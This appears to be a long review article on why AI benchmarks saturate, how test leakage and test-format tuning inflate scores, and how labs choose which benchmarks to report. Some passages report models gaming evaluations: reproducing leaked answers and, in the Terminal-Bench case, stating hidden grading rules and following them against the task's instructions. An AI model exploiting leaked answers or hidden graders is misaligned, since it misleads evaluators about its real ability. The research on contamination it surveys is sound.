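Akhtar and colleagues started with benchmarks from AI developers' reports and widely cited papers. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring and reasonably current leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. A team of 23 researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The paper counts both groups in its headline finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated. That share would be lower if it were calculated with the full question count.

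They tested six expectations about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Expectation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only tests were more saturated, but also older (48.9 months on average, against 32.9) |
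| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic tests | Expert-made tests were less saturated at similar ages; synthetic ones were too new to judge |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | A weak trend with age; no clear link with use after allowing for age |
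| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference |

The trend with age is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, age had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that included many properties. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but a model with so many factors can fit 60 benchmarks closely without predicting new ones well.

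The other consistent factor was size: larger tests were less saturated. This is partly a result of the formula. If the test in the earlier example had 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, the same scores of 92% and 90% would give an index of 0.46 instead of 0.93.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older tests saturate because developers repeatedly optimize for a fixed target, though they say their data can't establish the cause. A simpler explanation is that the older tests were written for weaker models. In the 2021 paper that introduced the maths problems behind Math-500, the best result was 6.9%, by GPT-2. OpenAI's o3 later scored 99.2%. Any large improvement in mathematical ability would have produced most of that increase, with or without tuning to the test.

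If tuning were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks that appear in more developers' reports should be more saturated. The correlation was only 0.05. However, the study included benchmarks from those reports only if they appeared in at least five, so it had few rarely used benchmarks for comparison.

The finding on private tests is weaker still. Suppose that secrecy halves the saturation rate, so that half of public tests saturate but only a quarter of private ones do. A sample of four private tests would still have a 26% chance of including at least two saturated ones, which would look like no benefit. The study therefore can't rule out that hiding test data helps. Experiments that deliberately put test questions into training data are a more direct way to study leaks.

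The evidence that expert curation helps benchmarks resist saturation is somewhat stronger. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, remained unsaturated despite years of use. But experts also made Math-500, one of the most saturated tests. The expert-curated benchmarks also differed in age from the others, so curation may matter less than the raw comparison suggests.

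### Solved tasks, stagnant tests and flawed tests

In practice, a high index means that the leading models have similar scores, whether or not they have mastered the task. On Math-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so the task is close to solved. On LiveBench, the top models were even harder to separate, but they scored only about 79%. The index doesn't distinguish these cases because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

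When models' scores bunch well below 100%, it might be a sign of a shared competency trap. If every lab uses much the same training recipe and their models all stall at 79%, the recipe may have reached its limit and a different one might do better. Akhtar and colleagues note that a stagnant benchmark can start separating models again after a major change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

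But some tasks may not allow a much higher score. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to tests of coding, maths, question answering and writing. Highly saturated maths tests all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing tests had stalled well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that the best answer to a writing task depends on the reader's taste, which the model has no information about. Graders who can't recognize small improvements could produce the same pattern. Either way, stagnation on a maths test is better evidence of a limited method than stagnation on a writing test.

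Errors in a test can also create a ceiling. If the answer key is wrong for 80 of 1,000 questions, a model that answers everything correctly will score 92%, and a model that scores much higher has probably seen the key. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including leaked questions, wrong labels and ambiguous wording. OpenAI found that the coding test SWE-bench Verified rejected some correct solutions. To tell a flawed test from an unsolved task, someone has to read the questions that the best models get wrong.

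### What solved questions still reveal

A score leaves out most of what a model did during a test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups tested whether transcripts of correct answers, including the model's reasoning and tool use, could show how capable the model was.

The researchers simulated saturation with past models:

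1. They divided model releases into half-year periods.
2. For each period, they found the questions that the three best models from the previous period had all answered correctly. These stood in for a saturated test.
3. They collected the new models' correct answers to those questions, so that accuracy could give nothing away.
4. They used several methods to predict each new model's ability from these transcripts. In the most successful one, pairwise judging, a language model compared two transcripts at a time.
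5. They checked the predictions against the new models' results on harder questions.

They measured ability with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

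Across 16 models, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or measured features such as length, did not reliably beat the baseline. Hiding the models' reasoning made the judge's error three to four times larger in coding, cybersecurity and science.

However, the baseline was easy to beat because it predicted that every new model would be as good as the average model of the previous half-year, and new models are usually better. A baseline that added the usual half-year of improvement would have been a fairer comparison.

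Pairwise judging failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. On maths, its squared error was 0.24 for three models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest version of the formula, an error of that size would mean predicting a 50% success rate on questions the models would get right 89% to 95% of the time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts reduced the error by only about half.

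This failure resembles a competency trap in measurement. Reading transcripts relied on experience with one type of model and underestimated the next type when an accurate estimate would have been most useful. The harder questions did show how capable the reasoning models were. Reading transcripts may therefore help to track refinements to a familiar type of model, but it is a poor substitute for harder tests when a new type appears.

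### The time-horizon tests

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has faced saturation in its own tests. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Estimating the time horizon requires tasks that the best models often fail.

By early 2026, METR's suite of software tasks had few left that were difficult for the most capable models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had expanded the suite weeks earlier, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

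When few tasks remain unsolved, the estimate depends more on statistical assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, but affected earlier models less. Time horizons are also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 models, found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

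METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

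METR published results from a new set of tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

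Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that recent progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and maths. Labs have deliberately targeted these areas, where a computer can check the answers. This would fit with labs being stuck with a familiar way of testing. But automatic checking also makes reinforcement learning work better, so labs would make faster progress in these areas even if they gave other skills just as much attention.

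It is unclear how far the gains carry over to ordinary work. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work. Some of that gap may come from the projection or from differences between the tasks.

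### What replaces a saturated benchmark

When a benchmark saturates, researchers often build a harder version. Six of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are MMLU or variants of it, including the harder MMLU-Pro and a corrected edition, MMLU-Redux. The other three are translations or multilingual editions. Because the study specifically searched for multilingual tests, the count exaggerates how often saturation leads to a close copy. But SuperGLUE also followed the language benchmark GLUE, and the October study of transcripts used the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions of the same school maths competition.

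Different benchmarks can also share an author. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-wrote Humanity's Last Exam, and Akhtar and colleagues studied both.

Other replacements are less similar. In Terminal-Bench, a model has to carry out a long series of steps on a computer, which takes different skills from choosing among four answers, but software still checks the result. METR's November tasks depart further from the usual kind of test, because people had to judge whether a model's work was good. However, METR doesn't train models, and a lab may not follow its example.

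Cost is one reason to choose tests that resemble the old ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars. Writing a new edition of an exam or reading old transcripts more closely costs far less.

Suppose the team in the earlier example of a trap used a much easier test, on which its practised method A and the new method B both scored 98. Practising B would no longer lower the team's score, so the pressure to stay with A would be gone. But the equal scores would also give the team no reason to choose B. Since A would still meet the target, the team might well keep using it.

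If a harder test of the same kind replaces the saturated one, the team's skill with A will probably carry over, A will lead again, and the trap will resume. If the new test requires abilities that A never developed, years of practice with A may help little, and B has a better chance. Saturation can therefore interrupt a trap, but a lab needs a different kind of test, or some reason besides scores, to escape it.

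Benchmarks saturate quickly, which makes a competency trap around any single one less likely. According to the published index, more than two-fifths of the benchmarks under two years old were already saturated, which leaves labs little time to become dependent on one. A trap around a whole type of test, such as questions whose answers software can check, could last much longer because the skills carry over from one benchmark to the next.

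The evidence on how saturated benchmarks are replaced is still mostly a list of examples. None of these studies follows a group of benchmarks from saturation to replacement and records whether the subject, format and grading changed. Such a study could also check whether different labs or methods took the lead when the type of test changed. Leaders that stayed ahead through every change might simply be the best, but if new ones often took over, good alternatives had probably been scoring poorly on the old tests.

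## Experiments on tuning models to a test

A lab that tunes a model to a test may be specializing well if the skill it gains carries over to other work. Otherwise, the lab has practised something of little use and may have neglected a better method in the meantime. Researchers have checked whether the skill carries over by giving models new questions of the same kind, altered versions of familiar tasks, and tasks that look nothing like the test.

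### Rebuilt image tests

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years raising their scores on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures in ten classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both to find out how much of the improvement was real. They took pictures from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on the old and new images.

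Every model did worse on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. The obvious explanation is that researchers had fitted their models to the old images. In that case the newest models should have dropped the most, because they came at the end of the longest series of adjustments to the same test. They actually tended to drop less. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was roughly

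new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet it was worth about 1.1 points. The models also stayed in almost the same order.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, scores returned nearly to the original ImageNet levels. So a careful attempt to repeat the procedure had produced a test more than ten points harder. In any later comparison between an old test and a fresh one, a lower score on the fresh test may only mean that its questions are harder.

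*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could see their rank on one set of data throughout a contest, but a separate set, used only once, decided the winner. A comparison of the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

### Why rankings can survive heavy reuse

Machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, although statistics textbooks recommend keeping it locked away. Moritz Hardt, who studies benchmarks at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has tried to explain why this did so little harm. The institute's essay attributes it "mostly" to "sheer luck", but arithmetic also explains part of it.

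A test score gives a developer very little information. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and keeps the one that does best on a test of 10,000 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points. The highest of 1,000 independent scores will typically be about 3.2 standard errors too high, so the chosen model will look about one point better than it is. With a million variants, the gap would still be only about 1.5 points. Variants of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the gap smaller.

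Small tests offer less protection against inflated scores. With 500 questions, the luckiest of 1,000 variants would look about four points better than it is, which is as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on some current leaderboards. A developer who combines the feedback from many submissions can inflate the score more than one who just picks the best submission. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, tuning to a test doesn't always invalidate the result, but the test may need to be much larger to give the same confidence.

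Rankings can also stay correct despite errors that affect all models alike. Suppose 20% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 68%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still ranks higher. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the group proved noisy labels need not make a ranking wrong, and that with unreliable labellers it is best to collect a single label for each item. In the group's ImageNot experiment, even the size of each design's improvement over earlier designs carried over to the new dataset.

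These results are good evidence that tuning to ImageNet produced skills that were useful for other pictures. But the ImageNet-era designs were all trained on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so a model can rank higher because it was trained on more data relevant to the test. Language models are also ranked on collections of many tasks, and according to the Max Planck essay, adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the strongest ones.

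### Freshly written arithmetic

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k. To check that the two sets matched, they asked people to pick the one new problem out of five. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people, given 15 minutes, solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

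Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new ones at almost every size, as did several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of 2024, however, did about as well on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorized it.

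Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have removed leaked questions from only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that strong models learn to solve such problems even when they have seen some of the answers.

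Rewording a test's questions challenges a model less than giving it a new test. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. For *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, directly on nine tests and tried them on a tenth. The models got strong leaderboard scores on the tests they had seen but showed no meaningful ability on the tenth.

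### Practising the format of a test

A developer can prepare a model for a test without showing it the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). A developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text.

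Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

To measure the advantage, they tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is the gain from more computing power. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

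The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems to prepare them for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

Another experiment helped to show that the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. They had no advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, in which models normally choose the most likely continuation of a text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models had a large advantage, and their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed its multiple-choice format.

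Giving the models equal practice moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking and 7.7 in the GSM8K ranking, and one model moved 21 places. Before this practice, the Pythia family did no better than guessing, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly superior. Afterwards, models from both families did about equally well for the computing power used to train them. A lab that chose between them by their original scores would have dropped Pythia because it had less practice, just as the team in the worked example dropped method B.

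The maths result is harder to interpret than the multiple-choice one, because training on 600,000 maths problems gives a model practice with the format but probably also teaches it some maths. The experiment shows that the older models could catch up with little extra training, but it doesn't show that the newer models' ability was false.

In a larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tuned 61 models equally for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks,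 and after tuning a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

Much of the apparent specialization therefore came from differences in preparation. This is encouraging for a lab that tunes to a few tests, because a model with high potential on one test is likely to have high potential on the others. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple choice. Equal training also makes up only for the practice a model has missed, not for the years that engineers might have spent developing a different kind of model. A design that nobody had developed would not have been among the 61 models.

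Labs have little reason to tune their rivals' models to a test as thoroughly as their own. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat benchmark competition as a game in which developers decide how much effort to spend on raising their scores after pretraining. They find that such games have no Nash equilibrium under current rules, so some developer can always gain by changing its strategy. If the organizer tunes every model before the test, the game has one equilibrium under mild conditions, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. The proofs concern idealized developers, but they suggest that labs keep tuning because of the contest's rules, even if none is mistaken about its own methods.

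### Catching up without an answer key

Reasoning models raised the same question again, because their developers reported large gains from extra training on maths. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied two small maths models and many versions that other researchers had trained further. They gave each model a short course of practice before testing it:

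1. The model practised on one problem with a known answer, which taught it the format.
2. It then answered the test questions repeatedly, and training rewarded whichever answer it gave most often. The researchers did not use the correct answers at this stage.

Before the practice, the specially trained versions of the larger model had reported scores averaging about 27 percentage points above the original model's. Afterwards, the difference nearly vanished. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers had them practise on half of one test and scored them on the other half, where they did almost as well.

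One exception, a model trained on the outputs of the much stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. So some training added an ability that brief practice could not, though much of the rest seems to have brought out an ability the models already had.

Someone who needs a maths problem solved today is better off with the tuned model, but a lab deciding what to develop next could be misled. It might credit a complicated training method with a gain that almost any practice would have produced. A low score can also lead people to underestimate an untuned model. On a test of medical diagnosis, untuned models scored poorly at first, but after practice their accuracy was comparable to that of doctors.

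### Leaked and altered coding tasks

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, most of which involve fixing real bugs in public software. By September 2026 the best score was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The bugs, discussions of them and the corrected code are online, so a model may have seen the solution in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks (cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026).

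It is harder to determine how much this raises scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares the ten best entries' scores before and after excluding tasks that appeared contaminated. Scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified, enough to lower a score of 75% to 66%, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a harder related benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by over 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, but by under 10% on shorter ones. One would expect this pattern if models rely on memory mainly when they can't work out a solution.

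Other evidence of memorization is more ambiguous. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly identified the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, compared with up to 53% on projects outside the benchmark. But *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that people selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which may make the right file easier to guess. That audit examined nine setups from a leaderboard for AI agents and found that many were open to contamination, but it confirmed fewer actual cases.

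Some developers now try to correct for leaks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench tests for signs of memorization before reporting results for Claude Opus 4.7 and left out the tasks it flagged. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses 100 newly written tasks and keeps 76 of them private. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live regularly add new tasks. Newer tests can still leak. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which models did "substantially worse" once they could no longer reach leaked solutions and hidden information about the grading.

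*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", optimizing for a benchmark without using its test questions, from "benchleaking", in which the questions themselves enter the training data. The paper looks for benchmaxxing with MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

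Both models kept more than four-fifths of their original scores, and Kimi stayed ahead. Some of the drop may not come from tuning, because the changes could have made the tasks harder, as happened by accident with the new ImageNet pictures. Results for a model that could not have been tuned to the original tasks would help separate the two explanations.

There are more direct signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen material from another test, Terminal-Bench. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden grading script checks that each voice stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the task didn't mention them. In normal work, the model stated at least one apparent hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge counted these cases, and a model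 could guess some of the rules from general knowledge, such as the usual range of a soprano. But an earlier audit had found that the model sometimes kept following a hidden rule after the researchers changed the task to contradict it.

The clearest leaks were in base models, which have been through pretraining but not later training. The researchers gave four of them a few solved examples and a question, then let them continue the text. Some reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, along with the reference answers. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

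| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE went from first place to last, but this doesn't prove that it was the weakest model, because the adjustment gives no credit for leaked questions, even those ERNIE could have solved unaided. ERNIE reproduced about 80% of GSM8K, and its published scores imply that it solved about 86% of the remaining questions, compared with 91% overall. On OpenBookQA, a science test, they imply that it solved 97% of the remaining questions, compared with 99% overall. Some of the remaining questions may have leaked undetected. Still, its fall in the ranking is better evidence that its scores are unreliable than that it lacks ability.

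Unreliable scores can mislead a lab that uses them to choose a training method. If one data mixture happens to contain more leaked questions, it may score higher without being better, and the lab will then train its next model on it.

### From checkable maths to conversation

New questions and altered tasks still resemble the test. A harder challenge is to train a model on problems with checkable answers and see whether it improves at tasks a computer can't easily score. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Each run applied the same reinforcement learning procedure to 5,000 prompts. The runs differed only in the prompts and the source of the reward, which was either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

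They measured conversational ability with Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, two tests in which another language model compares the trained model's responses with a reference model's. The table shows the main results as percentages.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, with answers checked | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
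| Maths, with reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, with reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 | 61.2 |
| Half checked maths, half conversation with reward model | 81.0 | 81.7 | 76.3 | 46.5 |

Maths training transferred surprisingly well. It improved coding as much as conversation training did, and it produced about 71% of conversation training's gain on Arena-Hard and 45% of its gain on AlpacaEval. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a wider range of subjects, did not close the remaining gap. It scored 65.0% on Arena-Hard and 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

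Transfer in the other direction was nearly complete. The model trained on conversation almost matched the maths-trained model on MATH500, but scored lower on the hardest competition problems (11.7% against 14.3%).

Partial transfer could help keep a lab in a competency trap. If maths training also raises a lab's conversation scores, the lab may see no need to train on conversation directly, and so miss the larger gain that would bring. In this experiment, the alternative was easy to find and required no more resources to try. Each run took about three hours on one machine, so a lab that ran the comparison would have discovered its mistake within a day.

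The experiment has two limits. A base model has had little practice at answering questions, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format, which Wang and Heckel measured. This doesn't explain all of the improvement, because most of the maths gain came from fewer reasoning errors. The conversation scores also came from a language model, whose preferences may partly match the reward model's. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, but a judge's preference after one exchange is much easier to measure than whether an assistant gives good advice over several months.

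### Proofs that no benchmark asked for

The strongest evidence that AI ability extends beyond tests comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

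Four days later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). It means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. The best earlier methods needed about n^2.37, and many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2. OpenAI had published the n^2.25 method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better.

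Leaked answers can't explain either result, because nobody had the answers. For matrix multiplication, a model that repeated experts' expectations would have been wrong. Familiarity with a test format can't explain the proofs either. If labs' long focus on maths problems contributed to this ability, it produced far more than high scores on maths tests, and the labs look much more like successful specialists than like organizations stuck with an inferior method.

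It is uncertain how much tuning to benchmarks contributed. Larger models, better data and more computing time may have mattered more. Alpöge also guided Claude's approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". There is also no comparison with a lab that spent as long developing a different method.

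Both proofs are in a field where a computer can check the answer, so they don't show that labs put equal effort into work that is hard to score. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) contrasts such fields with open-ended writing. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in maths and coding because a program can reliably reward a correct answer. No such program exists for good prose, and models optimized without one tend to write fluently but badly. The researchers are trying to train a reward that recognizes expert writing, but they first need a way to measure success, which Lean already provides for proofs.

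## Surveys of which tests labs report and how leaderboards are used

An evaluation monoculture exists when many labs rely on the same few tests, or on the same kind of test. It would make a competency trap harder to escape, because labs would tend to give up on the same promising methods. Labs rarely disclose how they make decisions, so researchers have looked for a monoculture in the scores labs announce and the public leaderboards they compete on.

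### The benchmarks in release announcements

Baack and colleagues studied the press releases and blog posts for 139 AI models that 11 developers released in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different benchmarks. The table shows how many developers used each benchmark. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the published figures.

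| Developers highlighting the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 63.2% |
| 2 | 30 | 13.0% |
| 3 | 23 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 or more | 17 | 7.4% |

When benchmarks are counted by release instead of by developer, 89 appeared only once and 31 appeared twice, which is more than half of the total. This is strong evidence against a simple monoculture in which every lab reports the same tests.

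However, these counts make labs look more different than they are, because a benchmark that one lab mentioned once counts as much as one that nearly every lab uses. Suppose ten labs all report the same five tests, and each adds ten of its own. About 95% of the 105 tests would then appear at only one lab, yet a third of each lab's tests would be common to all ten. In the real data, AIME 2025, a school maths competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, the tenth most common benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Some of the variety also reflects different products, since a model that generates video needs different tests from one that writes code.

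Labs are more alike in the kinds of test they choose. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks, 13 cover maths, academic knowledge or coding, and the other two cover factual recall and following instructions. All 15 can be marked automatically against an answer key or a set of software checks. The published percentages imply that 51 benchmarks in the whole set tested maths, 45 general knowledge and reasoning, and 25 coding, with some counted more than once. Only two tested writing style, two health advice, and two whether a model keeps to its instructions over a long conversation. Baack and colleagues found none that addressed bias or safety.

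Different tests of the same kind may lead labs to the same choices. In the experiments that gave 61 models equal preparation, 24 benchmarks then ranked the models in much the same order. Two labs that prefer different maths exams could therefore reject the same unusual method.

Over the course of 2025, labs also mentioned tests of maths, coding and general knowledge less often in their announcements, and tests of AI agents more often. All 12 benchmarks for planning a series of steps were new that year. About 60% of the benchmarks dated from 2024 or 2025, so labs were not just reusing old tests. Chinese and Western developers also favoured different tests. MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, ranked second in the West and thirtieth in China.

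Baack and colleagues classified the benchmarks themselves because developers labeled them inconsistently. Developers presented LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as a test of coding in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others they listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI once used it to illustrate "cost-efficient intelligence". One researcher classified the benchmarks and the others reviewed the results, so the counts by subject are less certain than the counts of benchmarks.

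### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

Labs that highlight different benchmarks may still compete on the same leaderboard. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena, converts visitors' votes into scores with a formula similar to the one used for chess ratings. If two models have scores A and B, and ties are ignored, then

chance that a visitor prefers the first model = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

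A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, while a lead of 10 points means winning just over 51%.

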